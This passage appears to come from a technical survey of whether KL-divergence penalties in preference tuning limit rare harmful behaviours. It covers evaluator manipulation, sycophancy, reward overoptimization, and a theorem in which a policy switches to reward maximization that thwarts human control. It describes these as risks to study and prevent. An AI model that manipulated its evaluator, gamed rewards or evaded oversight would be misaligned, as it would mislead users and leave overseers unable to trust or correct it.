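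Tuning also need not reduce the number of questions a model can solve. When the same authors trained another model on worked solutions from a fixed dataset, it solved at least as many questions as before on all six mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning from the same starting model and dataset reduced the number solved on four of the six, at 256 samples per question.

### From checkable answers to manipulation

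A researcher could make the same comparison for manipulation by fixing a set of prompts, a sampling budget and a judge, then counting the prompts on which each model gives an answer that steers the evaluator. In the graph-coloring experiment, training turned a behavior that almost never appears in a single sample into the default, though the reference model could already produce nearly all of it given enough samples. Training might also make some form of flattery the default if it were equally rare and the evaluator rewarded it.

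The counts of 48 and 175 do not apply to manipulation, partly because manipulation is much harder to check. A program can verify a graph coloring, but recognizing manipulation takes a person or another model, and either will make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000. It will wrongly flag about ten in 10,000 honest answers, so it cannot establish a base rate of one in 10,000.

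Many of the 793 questions that neither model solved probably required knowledge or skill that the models lacked. Agreeing with a mistaken user takes no such skill, so it is more likely to be well within effective support than a convincing false proof or a lie tailored to one lonely person.

ProRL's training also differed from the case the argument describes. It used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model, so the penalty did not keep the policy within a small divergence of one fixed starting point throughout training.

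### Measuring a behavior too rare to see

Suppose a tester samples 10,000 answers and finds no manipulation. If manipulation occurs at rate p, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below that. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce about 750,000 cases daily. Halving the bound takes twice as many samples, so ruling out a rate of one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion answers with no manipulation. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating such a rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100 billion answers.

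Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. The tester samples from an altered model that shows the behavior more often, then weights each case by how much less likely that text is under the original model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are manipulative, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated rate for the original is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Finding a few cases by sampling the original directly might have taken tens of thousands of samples.

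Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the idea to rare prompts, asking how often a randomly generated input would make a given token the model's top choice. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs through models of one to four layers to establish true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that fit a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate to its tail. The extrapolation methods don't need an actual example of the behavior.

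*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searching for inputs often finds no example of the rarest targets, which makes the estimate zero. The paper's method works on internal values and breaks one very rare event into a series of more common steps, so that a one-in-a-billion event could become nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike, this method had a lower error than the best earlier extrapolation method in two of three small models and nearly tied in the third. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that a safety tester may prefer.

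Both studies concern single tokens and rarity across inputs, but the third premise also depends on how often a behavior appears among many answers to one prompt. Angell and colleagues estimated such rates by adding a vector to a model's internal activations that made it misbehave more often. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a rate near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also measured sycophancy in two instruction-tuned models on 20 leading prompts, and found it much rarer than invented facts. They chose leading prompts because they thought a typical harmless prompt had a negligible chance of getting a sycophantic answer.

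Yang and colleagues estimated the rates of events as rare as one in a billion by training a copy of the model to produce them. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the copy's training included. The events were mostly appearances of a particular token in the output, so the true rates could be calculated. Although the copy's training included a KL penalty, it could amplify events that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, because every training step directly raised the chosen token's probability. Training on approval has no such direct signal for a behavior that never appears in its samples.

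Importance sampling can underestimate how often a model flatters. If the altered model produces only crude praise, its samples will contain few or no cases of subtle flattery, and the estimate will probably be too low without any warning. Liu and colleagues leave the model unaltered. They pause generation at intervals, copy partial answers that seem headed toward the behavior, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. When the behavior's rate was near one in 80,000, their best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. But its samples remain usable if the definition of the behavior changes, which is useful for studying manipulation because people disagree about what counts. When they broadened the definition of a toxic story, estimates from two methods that sample from an altered distribution were about 60% too low, while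 the better versions of their own method stayed within about 2%.

To account for variation among prompts, Jones and colleagues measured how often a behavior occurred on each of a few hundred prompts, took the ten highest rates, and extrapolated to the highest rate in a much larger set. Using 900 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of forecasts about dangerous instructions. Their experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and they assumed that the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones. The forecasts also apply to an unchanged model, so a low forecast for a reference model does not establish how often the behavior will appear after tuning.

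## How far a KL budget can raise a rare answer

A tester who knows how often the reference model shows a behavior can calculate the smallest KL divergence at which a tuned policy could show it at a given higher rate. This minimum grows only logarithmically as the behavior gets rarer. A KL budget, which limits the total divergence over a whole answer, therefore protects much less against rare behaviors than a developer might expect.

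### The smallest divergence for a given rise

Suppose the reference model shows a behavior with base rate q and the tuned policy shows it with rate p. Many different policies have that rate. The one closest to the reference multiplies the probability of every answer that shows the behavior by p/q, and the probability of every other answer by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Its KL divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

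No policy with rate p can have a smaller divergence. The divergence of any policy is the sum of three parts: this expression, p times the divergence among the answers that show the behavior, and 1 − p times the divergence among the answers that don't. The last two parts are never negative, and they are zero if the policy doesn't change the relative frequencies within either group.

The table gives the minimum in nats for several base rates.

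| Base rate | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

The minimum KL divergence needed to raise a rare behavior from probability q to probability p is close to p × log(1/q), less a correction of at most 0.69 nats. If the behavior starts out a thousand times rarer, the minimum rises by only 6.9 × p nats, or about 3.5 nats when the target is half of all answers.

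Raising a rare answer to a rate that is still small takes very little divergence. With 0.08 nats, a policy could go from manipulating one user in a million to manipulating one in a hundred. In the earlier antibiotics example, the manipulative answer rose from 1% to 12.6% at a divergence of 0.28 nats. That rise requires at least 0.21 nats, and the rest came from shifts in probability among the honest answers.

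### Limits on the average and limits on each answer

KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so a policy can multiply one answer's probability by a very large factor and still have a small divergence. A limit on each answer's ratio is much stricter. For example, if the limit is 1,000, no behavior can become more than 1,000 times as likely as before.

Best-of-n sampling can return a behavior only if at least one of the n draws shows it. The chance of that is at most n × q, where q is the behavior's probability in a single draw. Best-of-1000 can therefore raise a one-in-a-million behavior only to 0.1%, however highly the evaluator scores it. The KL divergence of best-of-1000 may be as high as 5.9 nats, and a policy limited only by a KL budget of that size could raise the same behavior to about 48%.

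The figure of 5.9 comes from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers long treated as the exact divergence of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better answer almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the n draws rarely repeat one, which is usually true of long chat answers.

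*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α that gives the largest ratios more weight as α increases. KL is the case α = 1, and in the limit of large α only the largest ratio counts. For best-of-1000, the bound is 5.9 at α = 1, 6.2 at α = 2 and 6.9 in the limit, so the average log-ratio is close to the largest one. By contrast, a policy that raises a one-in-a-million behavior to 10% with the smallest possible KL divergence has a divergence of 1.1 nats, but the logarithm of its largest ratio is 11.5.

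If rewards are bounded, the ideal policy under a KL penalty also has a limit on each ratio. When the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, that policy can multiply the odds of any behavior by at most exp(R/β). With R = 5 and β = 1, the factor is 148, and a one-in-a-million behavior stays below 0.015%. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 22,000, and the behavior could reach 2.2%. With β = 0.25, it could reach 99.8%.

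Developers have used far smaller coefficients. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early success of preference tuning, used β = 0.05 for its two final models. A one-point difference in reward corresponded to a predicted chance of about 73% that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring summary. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that summary relative to the other by e^20, or about 485 million. If training ever reached the optimum, a modest preference would therefore be enough to make a very rare kind of summary dominant.

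Jessica Taylor designed an AI agent, the quantilizer, around a limit on each ratio. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, motivates the design with the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings and may cause a crash, because its goal does not count a crash as a loss. The quantilizer instead ranks the possible actions by expected score and picks at random from a top fraction of them, weighted by how likely each was to begin with.

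A quantilizer that keeps the top 0.1% of a language model's answers makes each of them 1,000 times as likely and discards the rest. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log 1000, or 6.9 nats. For any non-negative measure of harm, its expected harm is at most 1,000 times that of the reference model. This bound holds even if nobody knows which answers are harmful, which is the main attraction of the design. But if one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers manipulates the evaluator, and those answers score highest, every answer the quantilizer gives will be manipulative.

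### Where the divergence can go

Researchers usually report KL divergence as an average over prompts, which can hide a large divergence on a few of them. Suppose a policy is identical to the reference on 98% of prompts and diverges by 10 nats on the other 2%. Its average divergence is 0.2 nats, but 10 nats is enough to raise the probability of a behavior from one in a billion to above 50% on those prompts. A policy that manipulated only the most susceptible users could therefore have a smaller average divergence than one that had become a little more polite to everyone.

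Answer length also makes reported divergences ambiguous. The sample code in Lambert's textbook sums the divergence over all tokens, but a developer may instead report the mean per token. A mean as small as 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token answer.

The sum can also be spread very unevenly across tokens. Suppose the reference model opens one reply in 1,000 with "You're absolutely right", and nearly always goes on to agree with the user when it does. If a policy always starts this way, the opening adds 6.9 nats of KL and the rest adds almost none, because the reference model would have continued the same way. Over a 500-token reply, the mean is 0.014 nats per token.

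Some training methods, such as ProRL, also change the policy from which divergence is measured. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures each round's divergence from the previous round's policy, and notes that this effectively weakens the penalty.

Resetting the reference to the current model after each round can greatly weaken the limit that a KL budget places on a rare behavior. If the behavior starts at one in a million and each round has a budget of 1.06 nats, the first round can raise it to 10% and the second to about 71%. Reaching 71% from the original reference in a single round would take 9.2 nats, more than four times the two budgets combined.

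### Divergences that researchers have measured

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists each tuned policy's KL divergence from the supervised model it started from. The summaries were short, and the human-written ones used to train the supervised model had 24 to 48 tokens. The table's last column applies the cost formula to each divergence.

| Policy | β | Divergence per summary (nats) | Rarest behavior it could raise to 50% |
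|---|---|---|---|
| Early model, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.35 | 1.8 | about 1 in 150 |
| Later model, 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 3.8 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Later model, 1.3 billion | 0.07 | 9.4 | about 1 in 600 million |
| Final model, 6.7 billion | 0.05 | 14.0 | about 1 in 6 trillion |
| Final model, 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 18.0 | about 1 in 17 quadrillion |

These are upper limits, not predictions. The final models wrote good summaries, and raters preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones. Much of the divergence probably came from ordinary changes in length, coverage and style, which add up quickly when they affect every token. But we cannot rule out from the measured figure alone that some of it went into making a rare answer more likely. A one-in-a-million behavior is guaranteed to stay below 1% on a given prompt only if the divergence on that prompt is under 0.08 nats, which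 is less than a twentieth of the smallest value in the table.

The same team also trained a policy until its KL divergence reached 250 nats. Its summaries were long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still gave the rough gist of the post. By then, the reward model's scores had become negatively correlated with human preferences.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100 nats. At 100 nats, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.1 points, a difference in score that corresponds to raters preferring the higher-scoring of two answers 52.5% of the time. The paper suggests that the penalty might have been wholly unnecessary.

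The paper also raises the question of whether tuning teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on some of its existing behaviors. It tentatively proposes a test that counts tuning as concentration for as long as reward grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling, which is pure selection, shows roughly this pattern at first. But selection over tens of nats could make behaviors common that the starting model would not show in a trillion answers, so tuning could pass the test even if the resulting behaviors had been outside the starting model's effective support.

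Developers seldom publish the divergence of current chat models. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient and plotted reward against the final divergence from the supervised model. Reward did not rise steadily with divergence, which the paper attributes to noise in training. For reasoning models, *DAPO* (2025) dropped the penalty because such models can diverge significantly from their starting point anyway. Lambert describes a reasoning training run on a 7-billion-parameter model without a penalty. Over about a million answers, the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed, a pattern he considers healthy.

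### When more divergence makes answers worse

A budget may still be useful if it stops training before the evaluator's mistakes dominate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where that happens. Human ratings would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies. At each stage they could compare the proxy's score with the gold score, which they treated as the truth.

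The gold score first rose and then fell as the divergence grew, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the change in the gold score:

- for best-of-n sampling, d × (a − b × d)
- for reinforcement learning, d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. If the first curve continues to hold, the gold score falls back to its starting level at four times the divergence at which it peaked. For the second curve, the multiple is e², or about 7.4. Gao et al. chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

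Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at about the same divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that tune on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality.

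Two of Gao and colleagues' results weaken the case for KL as a safety limit. First, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize, and pointed out that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small budget. Second, the KL penalty in their setup acted like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that this could depend heavily on the training settings.

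They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer improves them. Under their assumptions, random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because it would only slow the rise in the gold score.

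The experiment leaves out the mistakes that matter most for evaluator steering. It treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so an answer that exploits a flaw in the gold model counts as good. Gao and his co-authors say the study's main limitation is that it doesn't capture the gap between people's labels and their real intentions. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

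The most recent work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), relates the useful budget to the amount of feedback. It assumes that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A divergence of K can then raise the average true reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K). A budget of 2 nats therefore permits a gain of at most two standard deviations, and 18 nats at most six.

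The data also limit the gain. If there are M comparisons and a share s of their answers are relevant to any given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2sM)). Beyond a divergence of about log(1 + 2sM), further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes, because the comparisons hold no more information about which answers are truly better. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support a budget of only about 13.3 nats, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the largest possible gain by only 37%.

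To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and selected among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As predicted, the best gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell them apart. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

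### Rare answers with enormous rewards

The limit of σ√(2K) depends on extreme rewards being very rare, as they are under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from that model is arbitrarily close to zero.

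Suppose the average reward is zero and the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. One answer in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising the total probability of these answers to 1% lifts the average reward by about 10 points or more and requires a divergence of at least 0.15 nats (see the first table). One answer in 10^18 scores above a million. Raising the total probability of those answers to one in 100,000 also lifts the average by at least about 10 points, but requires only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of exceeding x were instead e^(−x), which is not heavy-tailed, raising the total probability of answers above 1,000 to 1% would require nearly 10 nats.

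When the extreme rewards come from error, such a policy gets a huge reward while its answers are on average no better than the reference model's. The penalty does not prevent this because the policy barely diverges from the reference model. A fixed KL target may not help either. According to Lambert, the first paper to tune language models on human preferences used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered β when it was below. Kwa and colleagues expect that under a fixed target and heavy-tailed errors, training would make the exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence, and true value would probably end near where it started.

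They also prove that reducing β makes the average true value grow without limit if the error is not heavy-tailed, the error is independent of an answer's true value, and true value has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies, they used open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores of the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that maximized one reward model's score. The best one scored only about 2 points above ordinary answers, and the chat model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it in 1% of answers would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

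This suggests that extreme rewards were not the main problem in the reward models they tested, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. It does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and his co-authors think it fell because a proxy's errors are not independent of true value, so the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad. If so, true quality can fall even without heavy tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why preference tuning has worked as well as it has.

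A rating scale with a top score rules out the extreme case, which requires an enormous reward, but a model can still steer its evaluator in ordinary ways, such as using flattery to get 10 out of 10.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes the chi-squared divergence as the penalty instead of KL. KL is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so a single answer whose probability has grown a millionfold adds far more to the penalty than it would under KL.

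The smallest chi-squared divergence that raises a behavior from q to p is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). The cost of reaching 50% now grows in proportion to rarity:

| Base rate | KL divergence needed for 50% | Chi-squared divergence needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 249 |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 | 250,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 | 250 million |

Under a chi-squared budget of 10, a one-in-a-million behavior cannot rise above about 0.3%. The budget also prevents the average of any score from moving by more than the score's standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of the divergence. This limit rules out Kwa and colleagues' construction as long as the standard deviation is finite. In the example with a chance of 1/x³, the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

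To apply the penalty to language models, *Correlated Proxies* adds a term to the training loss for each sampled answer. The term is the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two models, plus the inverse of that ratio, minus 2. It is zero when both models give the answer the same probability and positive otherwise, and its average equals the chi-squared divergence.

However, a chi-squared budget also severely restricts harmless changes. If a new style makes each token of a 500-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 40 billion times more likely. A policy with a KL divergence of K has a chi-squared divergence of at least e^K − 1. For the summarization model at 18 nats, the chi-squared divergence is at least 66 million, which is far too large to guarantee anything about a one-in-a-million behavior. Holding that behavior to about 3% would require a chi-squared budget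 of 1,000, which would also keep the KL divergence below 7 nats, half that of the larger final summarization model.

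## Why staying close to the model is not staying close to people

A KL or chi-squared budget limits how far a tuned policy diverges from its reference model. But the argument's third premise is plausible because of what people write, and even a pretrained model is only an estimate of what people write. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that a policy can stay close to such an estimate and still do things that the people who wrote the training data never would.

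### Two tiny divergences and an infinite one

The tuned policy and people can both have a small KL divergence from the model while the policy's divergence from people is infinite. Ordinary distances don't allow this, since two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. The paper proves the claim with a two-outcome example. Suppose people always give answer A and never answer B, a model trained on their answers gives B one time in 200, and the tuned policy is identical to the model. The policy's divergence from the model is zero, and the people's divergence from the model is 0.005 nats. But the policy's divergence from people is infinite, because it sometimes gives an answer that they never give. The example works for any positive tolerance, because making B rarer shrinks the people's divergence from the model, while the policy's divergence from people stays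 infinite as long as B is possible.

A gap between the model and people can remain because training on text minimizes KL(people ‖ model), an average over what people write. Text that nobody writes doesn't enter the average, so putting 1% of the model's probability on such text raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats. The penalty in preference tuning instead averages over what the policy generates, which may be the text on which the model was wrong.

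The gap can also be large when both divergences are finite. Suppose people show some behavior once in a billion answers and the model shows it once in a thousand. This error adds about 0.001 nats to the model's divergence. By the formula for rare behaviors, a policy that shows the behavior half the time can be as close as 2.8 nats to the model, but it is at least 9.7 nats from people. A developer can measure only the divergence from the model.

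### What an ideal imitator has to leave open

The paper's main theorem concerns an imitator that predicts by Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, which favors simpler hypotheses. The imitator then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and uses them to average the programs' predictions.

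Trusted people take the first actions in one long history, and the imitator predicts how they would continue. A policy then takes over and maximizes some reward within a KL budget that covers its whole lifetime. At some point an event E happens for the first time. The paper's example is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions. Write a second program that copies the first until E happens and from then on searches for the actions with the highest reward.
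2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, D. These bits describe E, the reward, and a number that tells the search when its plan is good enough, plus some fixed code. The second program's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−D) times the first's.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions. No evidence can separate them, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
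4. This holds for every program. When E happens, programs that predict reward maximization therefore hold at least 2^(−D) of the total weight.
5. A policy that now maximizes reward has a divergence from the imitator of at most D × 0.69 nats, however long it continues. (The theorem as printed has a looser constant, 1.44 nats per bit.)

Most of the policy's KL divergence from the imitator accumulates at the start. Once the policy has taken a few reward-maximizing actions, the imitator gives more weight to the programs that predicted them, so further actions of the same kind become likely under the imitator too. The policy can also imitate people until a suitable event occurs, leaving its allowed divergence unused until then.

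The argument depends on reward maximization having a short description. The resulting actions may be intricate, but "search for the plan with the highest total reward" takes little code. The bound is the same however well the people behaved, because the imitator has never seen what they do after E.

If D were 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, and the policy could make the switch with a KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats. The paper calls the fixed code small because it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but it gives no figure. If D were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, more than any divergence reported for a single answer. The theorem therefore gives little reason to worry about a chat model with a separate limit of 10 nats for each conversation. It gives more reason to worry about a long-running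 agent, because a limit of 0.01 nats per action adds up to 1,000 nats over 100,000 actions.

For the theorem to matter, a policy that earns near-maximal reward must also be harmful. The paper takes this premise from earlier theoretical work and considers an agent that could secure the highest reward permanently only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward. The theorem proves that such a policy could fit within the KL budget, but not that training would find it.

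Replacing KL divergence with another measure doesn't by itself keep a policy close to people. In the proof, no sequence of actions becomes more than 2^D times as likely, so even a direct limit on this increase has an effect only if it is below 2^D. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, does much worse. A limit of 1% would let a policy move 1% of its probability to actions that no person would take. The paper proves that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the imitation of people is perfect. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the original model.

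### Why more human data helps so slowly

In the theorem, showing the imitator more of what people do helps close the gap only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. The paper compares the simplest new event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest one in the second month. The complexity of the simplest event still to come provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

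The proof uses simple events, such as the arrival of a particular numbered step, so every new step counts as unprecedented. Describing a step's number takes roughly 20 bits after a million steps and 30 after a billion, plus a small overhead. A thousand times more data therefore raises the bound by only about 10 bits, or 7 nats.

This also shows how little the theorem requires of a "new situation". "People will behave as usual until step 1,000,001 and then maximize reward" counts as a serious possibility merely because its description is short. The theorem also ignores running time, since the search in its proof is short to write down but would take far longer than any real network has to compute a token. The authors acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but they regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning and think that better learning systems may come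 to resemble it. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they, like Solomonoff induction, favor short programs.

Some trained imitators err in the opposite direction. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots, including a hand that opens a door. Neural networks trained to imitate an expert wrongly became more certain in situations unlike any in the demonstrations. The KL penalty then became too strong and pulled the robot toward the imitator's bad guesses. The robots learned much better when the imitator became less certain away from the demonstrations. Cohen and his co-authors argue that this same growth in uncertainty gives a reward maximizer room to act. The study covered continuous movements, not text, so it doesn't settle how a language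 model behaves in a new situation.

### The teacher that said nothing

One experiment tested whether a real language model assigns some probability to simple behavior that people would avoid. A policy was tuned against Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model. The policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment model gave a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for more positive replies. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

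The authors first tried the usual fixed penalty, but once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. With a heavier penalty, the policy never started to improve. They therefore built a limit into the network so that the policy could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the rest.

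With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. Each empty student reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Silent turns use very few tokens, so many of them fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or make every message empty, but it used almost all of that budget to move toward silence.

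In both cases, most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After a run of blank turns, Mixtral itself assigns high probability to more blank turns, so the policy could continue the pattern with little added divergence. The proof has the same structure, in which switching adds divergence and continuing afterwards adds little.

A policy with a budget of 10 nats can produce a behavior every time only if the model's base rate for it is at least e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. The authors doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the policy was probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data, although it was within 10 nats of the model. But nobody counted such conversations, and the true rate could be higher than real classrooms suggest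 because web text contains blank forms and broken transcripts.

If the paper's explanation is right, the silent teacher is consistent with the argument's second premise, because tuning only increased the frequency of something Mixtral could already produce. In that case, though, it is a problem for the third premise, that a model of human text will seldom do what people seldom do.

The authors then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the divergence allowed per token. At 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent as before, and at 20 nats they became more frequent. A longer conversation leaves more room after the switch. The authors advise developers to watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

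GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations without reference to the reward. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the policy with the larger KL budget, counting Mixtral itself as zero nats.

| Pair | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

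So both policies were worse than the untuned model, and a larger budget made the teacher even worse. The reference was a pretrained model, which satisfies the argument's first premise.

But silence is very different from strategy. To arrive at silence, the policy needed only a repetitive pattern and a badly designed reward, not a plan or any model of a person's weaknesses. The theorem depends on a link between high reward and simplicity, which the authors say they did not verify. Silence was probably the best policy for this reward, but that is not why it was simple.

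How far the result extends to manipulation probably depends on the kind of manipulation. "Agree with whatever the user says" is a short rule that a model could easily continue following once it had begun. A lie that would move one particular widow can't be reduced to a short rule, except "say whatever gets the highest rating", which the model could follow only if it could work out what would get that rating. The experiment makes it more believable that a model would drift into the first kind of manipulation, but provides little evidence about the second.

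### An imitator that asks for help

The authors propose changing the reference model and keeping the KL limit. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its hypotheses about people, so any hypothesis with some weight can keep a behavior possible. Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which keeps a short list of the most probable hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it.

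Suppose three hypotheses on the list assign probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero to a manipulative reply. The average is above zero, so a policy could make the reply more likely. The pessimistic imitator uses the minimum, which is zero, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can produce the reply. The minimums for all possible replies usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person what to do.

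This supplies the missing inequality. As long as the true description of the people is on the list, the imitator never assigns an action more probability than the people would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a policy kept within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. The parameter α controls the length of the list. If α is 1% of the starting weight on the true description, that description stays on the list forever with a probability of at least 99%.

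But nobody knows that starting weight, and in practice the true description may not be among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues call these the main weaknesses of their results. They also prove that requests for help become rare, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. However, the bound on that sum exceeds 10^31 when the starting weight is one in a million and α is 1% of that. Results were far better in their toy example, where an imitator of a travel agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's taste. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

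No one has built a language model this way, because the computation is intractable. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* suggests that an ensemble of models might approximate the short list, but is reluctant to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers all the important hypotheses. The paper also accepts that staying close to people could limit how far a system surpasses them.

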